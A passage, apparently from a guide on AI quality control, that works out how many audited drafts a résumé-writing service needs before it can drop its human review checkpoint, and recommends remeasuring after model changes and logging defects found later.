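In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, which gives a break-even rate of 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a small value *q*, a team needs about 3/*q* audited drafts with no errors, or 352 when *q* is the break-even rate. If the auditors find only 80% of errors, the team needs about 440. The sample above had 20 severe errors in 200 drafts, a rate of 10%, so the service is far from being able to justify removing its checkpoint.

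The team should measure the checkpoint again whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because the new version may make fewer errors but ones that are harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter face recognition settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting, people detected the remaining ones at less than half the rate they did at lower settings.

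Some errors will surface only after the three months end. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording each defect found later, with its severity, how long it took to find and the kind of review the work had received. If an employer discovers a false licence in month five, the service can look up who reviewed that résumé, how far into the session they were, and whether the licence was already in the draft they saw.
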